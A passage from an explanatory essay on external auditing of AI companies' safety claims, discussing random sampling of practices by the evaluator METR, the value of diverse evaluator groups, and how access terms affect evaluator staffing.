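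As the earlier calculation showed, evaluators can deter a developer from overstating its case without inspecting everything. Suppose METR picks a quarter of the company's safety practices at random each year. If a false statement about one of them stays in place for two years, METR has about a 44% chance of examining it. Random checks deter false statements only if the company cannot predict which practices will be picked, which is another reason to let evaluators set their own scope. They do little to prevent honest mistakes like the missing filters, because the company doesn't know it is making them.

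More evaluators would help, but it matters who they are. METR now works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and it assessed Google and Meta in the spring. If its methods have a blind spot, its reports on all four companies may share it. A second group with different methods would help more than six extra METR staff would, at least on the questions METR has already examined. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small specialist groups form consortia, so one team can cover biology, security and governance without each group learning all three.

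Evaluators also lack staff partly because of the terms developers offer. Three investigators who had six days on site would have achieved more in sixty days, and a skilled researcher has little reason to join an evaluator that spends months negotiating for access to a few files. Krell's test is whether Anthropic embeds more evaluators as its models become more capable. Anthropic could commit to this in advance, for example by promising to add evaluators in proportion to the amount of research it hands over to AI.
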